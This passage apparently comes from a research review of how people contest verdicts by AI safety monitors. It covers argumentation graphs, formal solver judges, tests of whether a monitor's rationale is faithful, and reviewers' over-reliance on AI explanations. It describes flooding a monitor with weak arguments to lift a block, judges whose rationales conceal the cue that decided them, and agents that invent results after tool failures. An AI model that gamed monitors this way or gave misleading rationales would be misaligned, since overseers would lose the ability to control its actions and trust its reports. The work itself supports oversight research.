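Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to step-by-step reasoning. That holds for the last column, but those results barely differ from the model's stated confidence. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the model's initial score for the claim, which no argument in the graph explains. With a neutral starting score, the verdict depends entirely on the arguments, which suits a challenger better but lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points here. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may produce better arguments.

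In one example, the method wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument scored at 0.9. A user spotted a fallacy in the argument and cut its score to 0.5, which reversed the verdict. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never lowers the claim's final strength, and doing the same with a con argument never raises it. Cutting a con argument's base score, as the user did, therefore never lowers the claim's final strength.

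An objection can meet the guarantee and still leave the claim's score unchanged, or change it too little to alter the verdict. If the monitor gives "the deletion cannot be undone" a score of exactly 1, the combined support is 1, and attackers scored below 1 cannot bring the claim down to the threshold, however many there are. The engineer would have to attack the supporting argument itself.

*MArgE* (2025) later extended the method by having several language models judge a claim together. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) extended it by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose base scores that lead to correct verdicts. It also added a third verdict, "uncertain", for final strengths between one third and two thirds. A monitor could send cases with this verdict to a reviewer.

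On 750 claims, training raised accuracy from 0.585 to 0.677, compared with 0.659 for the best version of the same model that answered directly. On 1,746 real-world claims, the best argumentative version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.471 and the best direct one 0.485. However, training made the scorer that reached 0.677 worse at ranking arguments by quality, and its rank correlation with the intended order fell from 0.878 to 0.709. Adding training on ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.921, but accuracy fell to 0.584. Training for correct verdicts therefore does not ensure that a single score is meaningful by itself, which an engineer disputing that score needs it to be.

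### Corrections that outlast the case

A correction to one engineer's graph does not carry over to the next engineer's. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. Their method, ArgEval, uses policy documents to build a shared graph for each possible decision. Each argument has a condition, and a program drops the arguments whose conditions a case does not meet.

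They tried it on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, using 360 invented patients and nine treatments. They took a version that matched 80.1% of the reference labels and looked at one patient whose recommendations were wrong. They adjusted a few base scores in the shared graph for one treatment and clarified the descriptions of two parameters that affect another treatment. The match rate across all patients rose to 87.8%, about the same as when the underlying language model answered directly.

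Dejl and colleagues demonstrated this only once, on a version they chose because it had room to improve. ArgEval's match rate ranged from 44% to 88% depending on the settings and the language model. A bad correction would spread to later cases as easily as a good one, so a company should probably let a reviewer correct the engineer's own case but require the rule-writers to approve any change to the shared graph.

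### Base scores and floods of weak arguments

The engineer's success depended on a reviewer scoring his argument at 0.7. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method used to estimate confidence as pivotal to the verdict. The argument's wording also affects its score. In the 2026 experiment by Freedman and colleagues, the untrained model's scores for paraphrases of the same argument had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. An argument that would normally score 0.55 could easily fall below the 0.5 the engineer needs just because he phrased it badly.

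Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, describe a design for labelling industrial data that recalculates the result after every edit a reviewer makes. The agent that writes an argument also sets its base score, and any argument the reviewer adds starts at 0.85. Under their formula, unlike DF-QuAD, an argument that nothing supports or attacks has a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, even if its base score is 0. They acknowledge that adding or removing an argument can therefore matter more than a modest change to its score. They suggest having a separate model assign the scores under a written standard, and giving no score to an argument whose source does not apply to the case.

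Enough weak points can also change a verdict. Suppose the claim stands at 0.6, as before, but the engineer cannot show that he named the directory and instead submits a series of vague points, each worth 0.2. The first three lower the claim's score to 0.502, and a fourth lowers it to 0.482, which lifts the block. A language model can produce such points with very little compute.

DF-QuAD counts four paraphrases of one point as four independent reasons. Jin and colleagues therefore discard a new argument if its text is too similar to what the graph already contains. This should catch paraphrases, but not four different bad arguments. Another defence is to count only the strongest argument on each side. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) describes a similar "max-based" rule, which favours the quality of attackers over their number. In the backup case, counting only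 the strongest arguments would also defeat the honest challenge, because the engineer's 0.7 is less than the 0.8 on the other side. Requiring a minimum score of, say, 0.3 would exclude the vague points and keep his real argument, but the verdict would then depend more on whoever assigns the scores.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) sets out the quadratic energy rule alongside DF-QuAD. This rule subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters', then adjusts the base score. It satisfies a stricter version of the two properties above, so a relevant objection always has some effect. It is also easier to flood, since two of the vague points would be enough to lift the block.

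The choice of rule can matter as much as the arguments. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim with a base score of 0.5, one attacker scored 0.9 and two supporters scored 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final score is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under the quadratic energy rule and 0.41 under a third rule. The paper reports 0.62 for a fourth rule, but the formula it prints for that rule gives 0.35. All four calculated scores are below 0.5, but a company with a threshold of 0.4 would get a different verdict from the third rule than from the others. The verdict record should therefore name the rule as well as the scores, and the operator should fix both before the dispute starts.

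### Deriving a verdict from extracted facts

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, February 2026) uses a logic solver instead of graded strengths for the final step. A language model first breaks the user's instructions into small conditions. A program reads what it can, such as prices and dates, directly from structured parts of the log. A language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the part of the log relevant to each one. A language model also writes the conditions as rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for formal proofs. Z3, an automated logic solver, then determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

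In one example, an agent plans a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and a rule that, if it books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent spends $750, but the flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The agent meets the budget rule but breaks the date rule, so the verdict is "unsafe".

For the backup deletion, the rule might be

$$\text{block}\iff\text{irreversible}\wedge\neg(\text{permitted}\wedge\text{covers this directory}\wedge\neg\text{withdrawn})$$

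A monitor that never received the engineer's message would set "permitted" to false. Once the reviewer corrects that entry and confirms that the permission covers the directory and is still in force, the action is no longer blocked. The engineer doesn't need to calculate a margin, and adding vague points wouldn't change the verdict. But the reviewer has to record even half-convincing evidence of permission as either true or false, and a single wrong entry can reverse the verdict.

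Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the behaviour of seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the average accuracy across the seven, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What the judge looks for | Model alone | Model with Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe actions | 59.9 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
| VitaBench | Broken constraints in orders and bookings | 66.2 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
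| Deceivers | Invented results after a tool failure | 65.4 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

The average gain over the model alone is 17.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 16.6% in the paper's abstract. In a separate test, judges with 7 billion parameters were over 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents ten times their size. The accuracy of ordinary language-model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

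The researchers also told agents which rules they had broken and let them try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%, and Qwen-7B's from 30.8% to only 49.4%. A precise objection evidently helps an agent revise its work if the agent is capable enough to use it.

Once the system has fixed every fact as true or false, a line of Python can evaluate the same formula and get the same answer. It is therefore doubtful that mathematical proof explains the advantage over Python checks in a single case, as Zhou and colleagues suggest it does. More of the gain probably comes from asking good questions and combining the answers by sensible rules. For the deception benchmark, the researchers prepared 15 questions and a handful of rules, one of which flags an agent that gives a substantial answer after a tool error without disclosing the error. The benchmark's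 labels follow nearly the same definition, so the 93.7% result partly reflects rules that fit the test.

In the main text, the reference labels instead come from a majority vote among three language models, one of which is the judge itself, Claude Opus 4.5. "Accuracy" therefore partly measures the judge's agreement with itself, and the other two models may make the same mistakes.

### What the solver takes on trust

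A verdict can be validly derived from a bad rule. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to send a customer list to an outside marketing agency at a given address. The agent sends it and mentions only afterwards that the file contains personal data. The verdict is "unsafe" because the rule requires both a warning and a confirmation before the file is sent. The user could reasonably object that naming the file and the recipient was the confirmation. All the extracted facts are correct, but the rule has no term for the user's request, so no correction to the facts would change the verdict.

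A rule can also change when it is translated from plain language into code. In the system's plain-language plan for an email scam, the agent commits a violation if it clicks a link without warning the user. In the corresponding Dafny rule, the agent commits a violation only if it encouraged the user and gave no warning. The difference is harmless in the published example, because the agent clicked nothing and did warn the user. But an agent that clicked an ordinary-looking link without saying anything to the user would break the plain-language rule and pass the Dafny one, and a reviewer who read only the plain-language version would not notice the discrepancy.

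In some of the experiments, a model gave the final verdict instead of the solver. The appendix lists an "Aggregator LLM" as part of the system for VitaBench, and a model called ShieldAgent gave the final pass or fail in the retry experiment. If a language model combines the results at the end, correcting a fact no longer guarantees a different verdict.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language models that split up the instructions and extract the facts. If the model extracting facts answers each of 15 questions correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 15 right in only 63% of cases, though many of the errors would not affect the verdict. The extractor in the deception test also received at most 1,500 characters of any file, so it could have missed facts later in the file.

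Someone still has to examine the log to correct one of these answers. The engineer could see from the record that the monitor had answered "no" to the question about permission and that this answer led to the block, but not why the monitor had given it.

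## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The monitor's rationale may not fill that gap. The rationale is that nothing in units 13 to 41 permits the deletion, and the engineer would naturally take that as the reason for the "no". But the same language model writes both the verdict and the rationale, and after outputting "block" it will tend to continue with text that supports blocking. Asking for the reasons first may not fix this, because the model may lean towards blocking as soon as it reads the path and then write an argument for that verdict.

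Suppose again that the word "backups" in the path causes the monitor to block the deletion, so refuting its stated reason doesn't change the verdict. The engineer submits unit 3, and the reviewer reruns the monitor with it. The monitor blocks again, and the stated reason is now that the permission doesn't name the directory. The engineer finds a message that names it, and the stated reason becomes that the message is three hours old. If the reviewer loses patience and lifts the block manually, the monitor will still block the next deletion from a folder with that name, and the operator will probably look for the fault in the rules on permission.

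### Right verdicts for other reasons

A rationale can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. If the monitor blocked the deletion because it found no permission, and its rationale gives that reason, the block is wrong but easy to challenge, because unit 3 shows that the engineer gave permission. A correct verdict can also come with an unfaithful rationale. If the engineer had withdrawn his permission at unit 35, the block would be correct, but a rationale that cited the withdrawal would be unfaithful if only the folder's name had produced the block. A company lawyer could write a sound justification for that block without knowing how the monitor reached it.

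A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a monitor's stated reasons produced its verdicts. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) collects 731 investigations of accidents, vehicle defects and server failures, in which an AI investigator must decide whether the evidence is enough to name a cause. Some agencies in the collection usually name a cause and others rarely do. On 64 test cases, a rule that used only the case's source reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0% (the average of its accuracy on cases with a known cause and on cases without one). GPT-6 Sol, which read the evidence, reached 81.8%. A monitor could likewise score well by relying on which team an agent works for, while still writing careful rationales about permissions.

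### Removing the cited evidence

The most direct test is to take away what the monitor cited and see whether it still reaches the same verdict. The tester removes the cited units from the monitor's copy of the log and reruns it. As a control, the tester also runs it on a copy that lacks the same number of uncited units, since any gap in a log might change the result. Each version needs several runs, because a monitor's answer can change even between identical requests. The result is a difference between two rates:

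$$D=P(\text{block}\mid\text{uncited units removed})-P(\text{block}\mid\text{cited units removed})$$

If the monitor blocks in 95% of the control runs and 90% of the others, $D$ is 0.05, and the cited evidence had very little effect on the verdict.

Bi and colleagues ran a version of this test. Removing the key evidence made Gemini 3.8 Flash only 7 percentage points less likely to name a cause than removing other evidence did. The difference was 6 points for an untrained model with 9 billion parameters. Training that model on worked investigations raised the difference to 26 points. Further training that rewarded only the right decision raised the model's balanced accuracy from 69.2% to 83.3%, but made it depend less on the evidence. The researchers chose the key evidence from GPT-6 Sol's answers, so they measured whether a model needed the important facts. An operator testing a monitor's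 own rationale would have to remove the units that the monitor cited.

A low $D$ can also mislead. The same fact may appear elsewhere in the log, or the monitor may have had two independent reasons, each enough for a block, in which case the tester has to remove both. The backup case is harder to test because the main reason for the block is a missing permission, which can't be deleted from the log. The tester can instead add a clear, current permission for that directory. If the monitor still blocks after reading it, the missing permission was not the reason for the block, or at least not the only one.

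### Changing a detail that should not matter

Another test is to change only one detail that the rules treat as irrelevant, then compare both the verdicts and the rationales. Here, the tester could rename the "backups" directory to "archive" throughout the log. If the block disappears and neither rationale mentions the name, the engineer has a far stronger complaint than any reply to the stated reason.

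Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six AI judges, which chose the better of two answers to a factual question or the better of two stories. The researchers attached invented labels to the two texts, such as "written in 2025" and "written in 1950", and then swapped the labels. The table gives some of the resulting shifts in how often the judge picked the first text, in percentage points. A positive shift favours the label named first.

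| Labels | Judge and task | Shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | GPT-4o, factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| New or old | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 | 0% |
| New or old | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B, factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's rationales never mentioned the label that was shifting its choices. In the last row, nearly half the rationales mention the label, but it hardly affects the result. A mention is therefore poor evidence that a factor mattered. However, the shift is a net figure, so a value near zero could result from changes that cancel out, and most of these judges are now well behind the best models.

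### Giving the cited evidence to a second judge

The tester can also give a second judge only the cited evidence, the rules and the proposed action, and ask for a verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) applies this idea to European Court of Human Rights cases. It instructs a language model to ignore outside legal knowledge and decide whether passages extracted from a case are enough to support the outcome.

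The second judge should not see the first one's rationale, because a plausible explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 AI judges checked answers to questions about images. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone and 29.7% of those shown with an ordinary explanation. Explanations written to be persuasive had about the same effect as ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, rejecting more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

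The second judge also needs a control, because it may reach the verdict without using the evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with items written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of those verdicts matched the ones the judges had given with the proper evidence. A tester can send the second judge evidence from unrelated cases and count how often it still blocks.

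If the second judge agrees with the verdict, that shows only that the cited evidence is enough to support it. The first monitor may still have relied on something else. If the second judge disagrees, either the first monitor used material that it didn't cite or one of the two reasoned badly, and a person has to check which.

### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned the label test into a formal standard. They consider faithfulness too hard to verify directly, because nobody can observe or control every feature of a text that might have influenced a judge. They test instead for cue invariance, which means that irrelevant cues change neither the judge's decision nor its explanation. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the cues, $r$ the judge's ranking of the texts and $e$ its explanation. With $X$ held fixed, the judge is cue-invariant if

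$$\Pr(r\mid X,C)=\Pr(r\mid X)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X]$$

where $\phi$ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label. A judge can satisfy the first equation and break the second, by writing its explanations around a label that has no effect on its decisions.

They built a new set of 1,000 summaries on subjects from business to mathematics. In most of the tests, a judge compared two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they worked under five conditions:

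- Blind: the summaries carry no labels.
- Truth: each summary carries its assigned source label, either "LLM" or "TradML" (for traditional machine learning). When one model wrote both summaries, the second label is of course fictional.
- Flip: the two labels swap places.
- Placebo: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

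Tapwal and colleagues also compared three ways of judging. In the baseline, the judge gives a verdict with a short explanation. In structured chain of thought, it first works through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In their own method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and may not yet give a verdict. The system then locks the notes, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The totals determine the ranking.

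The table gives the range across the five judges. The counts are out of 1,000 comparisons. The first summary is the one labeled "LLM" under Truth.

| Result | Baseline | Structured chain of thought | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, Blind | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| First summary wins, Blind | 460–550 | 97–206 | 34–93 |
| First summary wins, Truth | 750–1,000 | 660–920 | 39–90 |
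| First summary wins, Flip | 750–1,000 | 645–898 | 39–91 |
| First summary wins, Placebo | 230–1,000 | 127–880 | 39–97 |
| Verdict changes after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

The baseline judges split almost evenly without labels, but three of the five chose the first summary every time when labels were added. Working through the criteria let the judges recognise ties, but only when there were no labels. This matters for decomposed scores because a rubric alone did not stop an irrelevant cue from changing the result. Verdicts under Proof-Before-Preference barely changed with any of the labels. They were also the most robust when the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident.

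The Flip results are odd because the judges mostly stayed with the first summary after the labels were swapped. A simple preference for the "LLM" label should have moved their choices to the second. The main metric counts only movement towards the favoured label, so the baseline scores about 0 here, which looks perfect. Yet Gemma-2-9B chose the first summary 540 times without labels and 800 times with flipped ones, which clearly breaches the first equation. The labels evidently affected the judges, but it is less certain that the judges followed what the labels meant. No condition had a judge decide again with the labels unchanged, so the second request itself may have caused some of the reversals after the reveal.

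### Where locking the evidence did not help

Proof-Before-Preference did well largely by declaring ties. That was the right answer on these pairs, but a monitor has to allow an action, block it, or pass it to a person. The comparison with the baseline may also be unfair. The baseline's printed instructions allow a tie, while the discussion of the results describes it as forced to pick a side. Tapwal and colleagues tested only small models on one task and gave no confidence intervals.

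Some anchoring remained on the main metric, which reached about 0.77 for one judge under the Truth labels. That value is less alarming than it looks, because the metric divides movement towards the label by all movement, and there was very little movement. That judge shifted 1 percentage point towards the label.

The explanations are a bigger worry. Even when a judge's verdict stayed the same, the labels changed its explanation heavily, with a reported distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact figure is doubtful because, under the paper's formula of $(1-\cos)/2$, a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be extraordinary for two explanations of the same pair of summaries. But if the explanations changed even half as much as reported, a stable verdict would not guarantee a stable rationale.

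The judge can also see the labels while it writes its notes, so any bias in what it chooses to quote would enter the locked record. A judge can also collect the right evidence and then decide against it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 claims for which the evidence was mixed and "conflicting" was an available answer. Four individual judges picked a side on 21% to 48% of them. When Xu asked again in a fresh session whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Having the judges break the evidence down themselves reduced the problem, but much of it remained.

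For the backup deletion, a monitor using this method would write down and lock its findings on permission and reversibility, with unit numbers, before it scored anything. The engineer would then at least have a fixed set of reasons to answer, since the monitor could not add new ones after he replied. The operator could also edit a locked note and rerun only the scoring. If changing "permission in unit 3" to "no permission found" leaves the score the same, the note's finding on permission did not affect the score.

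### Reasoning before the verdict

Monitors may still do better when they reason before giving a verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI judges contradict themselves, for example by changing their preference when two answers swap places. In the main experiment, the judges explained before deciding. Most became less consistent when told to give only a verdict. On hard comparisons, where all the answers came from one capable model, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse without explaining, while some of the strongest models held steady or improved.

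The reasoning evidently had some effect, at least for the weaker judges. But a model can become more consistent by writing out its reasoning and still omit the factor that decided its verdict. Feng and colleagues also had judges write one rubric for each question and reuse it for every comparison, which reduced contradictory preferences by 16.1%. This favours giving a monitor criteria that the operator fixes in advance over letting it make up reasons for each case.

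### Separate evidence for faithfulness and for monitoring

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a model's stated reasoning produced its behavior and whether that reasoning helps catch harmful actions are separate claims, and that evidence for one does not establish the other. The paper studies the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning of the model under supervision, but the argument applies equally to a monitor's own rationale. A monitor's success at catching harmful actions does not show that its stated reasons produced its verdicts, though an operator might reply that the reasons hardly matter as long as it succeeds.

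In their first case study, an AI model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers suppressed a pattern in its internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. That is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and 42% of its grades were right. Grading every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. The test set deliberately contained many cases that monitors get wrong, so 42% can't be taken as the jury's ordinary performance. But two people given the same material agreed with each other much better than the jury agreed with either.

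The second case study is the reverse. The researchers told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and the model sometimes switched to it. A monitor correctly identified whether the model had switched in all 22 test cases. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that caused the switch failed. Most of the written reasoning (73%) mentioned the professor, but it remains unknown whether those mentions reflect what happened inside the model.

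Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about oversight list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A verdict record could do the same in two lines, one on how often the monitor is right about deletions and one on whether anyone has tested its rationales. The second would usually be marked "assumed", and an engineer who read that would know not to base an appeal entirely on refuting the rationale.

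### Using a rationale that may be unfaithful

Even if a rationale fails every one of these tests, its statements can still be checked for accuracy. For example, whether units 13 to 41 contain a permission doesn't depend on why the monitor made a claim about it. A program can confirm that the quotations exist, and the engineer can check the rest against the log. If a statement is false, the operator loses its published justification for the block, even if nobody learns what caused the block.

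The reviewer can also decide the case afresh from the log, the rules and whatever the engineer adds, without needing a theory of how the monitor works. Plausible explanations swayed most of the judges in the image experiment, so it is probably safer to form a view before reading the rationale. The reviewer can then release the engineer's deletion that afternoon, but the monitor will still react to the word "backups" in the same way, so the operator still has to run the renaming test before the next engineer meets the same block.

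## How human reviewers use evidence and explanations

The engineer's appeal goes to the company's duty reviewer, along with the verdict record. The company could show the reviewer the whole record or hold back the rationale, the scores or the verdict itself. Holding something back might help because a plausible explanation can mislead people, as it misled most of the AI judges in the image experiment. Researchers call it over-reliance when someone follows an AI system's wrong answer but would have done better alone.

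### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what people should see when an AI helps them check facts. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for its users, with reference labels from specially trained raters. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They defined its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

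The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, were right 75.1% of the time without help, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority answer for each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it scored only 60.5%, and the crowdworkers' majority answers scored 71.3%. Using the people's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people took over only about 15% of the sentences:

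$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6\ \text{percentage points}$$

In a later run, people who saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict reached 84.5% accuracy on the same 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the sentences they then tested it on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

An operator could do the same by running its monitor several times on each action and sending a person the cases where the runs disagree. This would probably not have caught the blocked backup deletion. A monitor that never received unit 3 would find no permission on nearly every run, so its runs would rarely disagree, even though the verdict was wrong. That case reaches a reviewer because the engineer appeals.

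### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find out which parts of the AI's output helped. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the output: the search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts, confidence, or some combination. One of the nine saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups, in per cent. The 45 is an estimate calculated from the other two figures in its row.

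| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

Reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding a confidence figure to the full output didn't prevent the harm. People who saw only the verdict and the confidence figure also over-relied on the AI. Those who saw the verdict alone did worse when the AI was wrong, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

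This is probably because a verdict gives people an answer to adopt, and reasoning or a confidence figure gives them grounds for adopting it. With only quotations, they have to work out the answer themselves. The quotations can also be sound when the verdict is wrong, because the AI may find the right web page and misread it. On these sentences its verdict was wrong four times in ten, so hiding it removed an unreliable part of the output. Neither warnings that the AI could be mistaken nor the offer of a bonus that doubled their pay for accurate work stopped people from over-relying on it.

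Showing reviewers only the evidence was the one form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy ($p=0.023$), but with nine comparisons, one result of that size could easily be chance. Accuracy was 73.3% with evidence alone and 69.8% with the full output, a difference that was not significant. The harm from adding reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong was much clearer than this benefit ($p<0.001$).

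A disputed block is more like these 280 sentences than like the ones the AI was sure of. Most of the monitor's blocks in the earlier example were mistakes, so a reviewer who relied on its verdicts would uphold many mistaken blocks. Showing the verdict may do more good than harm when a monitor is nearly always right. Some of the more leading forms of help did beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

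### When practice removed the benefit

With practice, the crowdworkers' unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1% in a later round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with confidence now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. When people took over the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% unaided, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

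Some of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice. The 89.3% figure came from the first round, without evidence, and the run with evidence was open to people who had already taken part.

A duty reviewer who handles blocked deletions every week probably resembles the practised group. That isn't a reason to remove the evidence from the record, because a reviewer without cited units has to read the whole log, while fact-checkers without quotations can still search the web.

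### Explanations that quote the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, reported a result that looks more favourable to explanations. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each, including that a windmill could never generate the energy spent on building it. For each claim, everyone saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. In addition, 70 participants saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, 69 saw an explanation of its verdict, and the other 69 instead saw a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

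The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Participants used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They used wrong verdicts 32% of the time with explanations of certainty, 39% with explanations of the verdict and 36% with neither, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But only 55% to 57% of those given an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence, which is a risk if a monitor's rationale misdescribes the log.

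The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they used different comparison groups. Warren and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's verdict, so they measured what an explanation adds once people have both the verdict and the evidence. Jain and colleagues measured over-reliance against people who saw no AI output. Warren's participants accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts and may have over-relied on the AI in every group, but the experiment could not detect this.

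The tasks also differed. Participants could reject a verdict by asking for more research, without deciding whether the claim was true. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind had to choose a label or skip the sentence, and the researchers discouraged skipping. A reviewer of an AI monitor's verdict can ask for more of the log but eventually has to uphold or lift the block. Quoting evidence is not enough to make an explanation safe, because the reasoning that misled the Google DeepMind fact-checkers also cited its quotations by number.

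### Checking what an agent did

Reviewers who judge an agent's work have to follow a sequence of actions, and a better display may improve their speed more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to check answers that a web-browsing agent had found. Participants saw the agent's ordinary log with screenshots for every task, and for half of the tasks they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant log entries.

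Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the checklist, a difference far too small to be clear with 12 people. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the log. But when they missed an error, the checklist raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers had built the checklist from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick.

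The entry "Authorised: no permission found" in the sample record could mislead a reviewer in the same way, because it looks like a settled fact. In an earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. One participant preferred a checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. The record should therefore list the units the monitor did not see in a prominent place, preferably next to the authorisation finding.

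### Whether expertise protects a reviewer

Experience helps people resist wrong advice, though not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers of brain scans. The few very experienced readers rated the same 19 of 30 readings as normal with or without the false findings.

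Breast screening is a closer parallel to an appeal, because a second radiologist often reviews a first reader's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI or by a colleague. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them who had given the first opinion raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI gave the first reading (80.8% versus 85.0%), mainly because it raised more false alarms.

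Before they started, these radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which may have made them more sceptical. A company could give its reviewers a similar summary, stating, for example, how often the monitor's blocks on deletions are wrong and that missing messages are a common cause.

### Putting the evidence first

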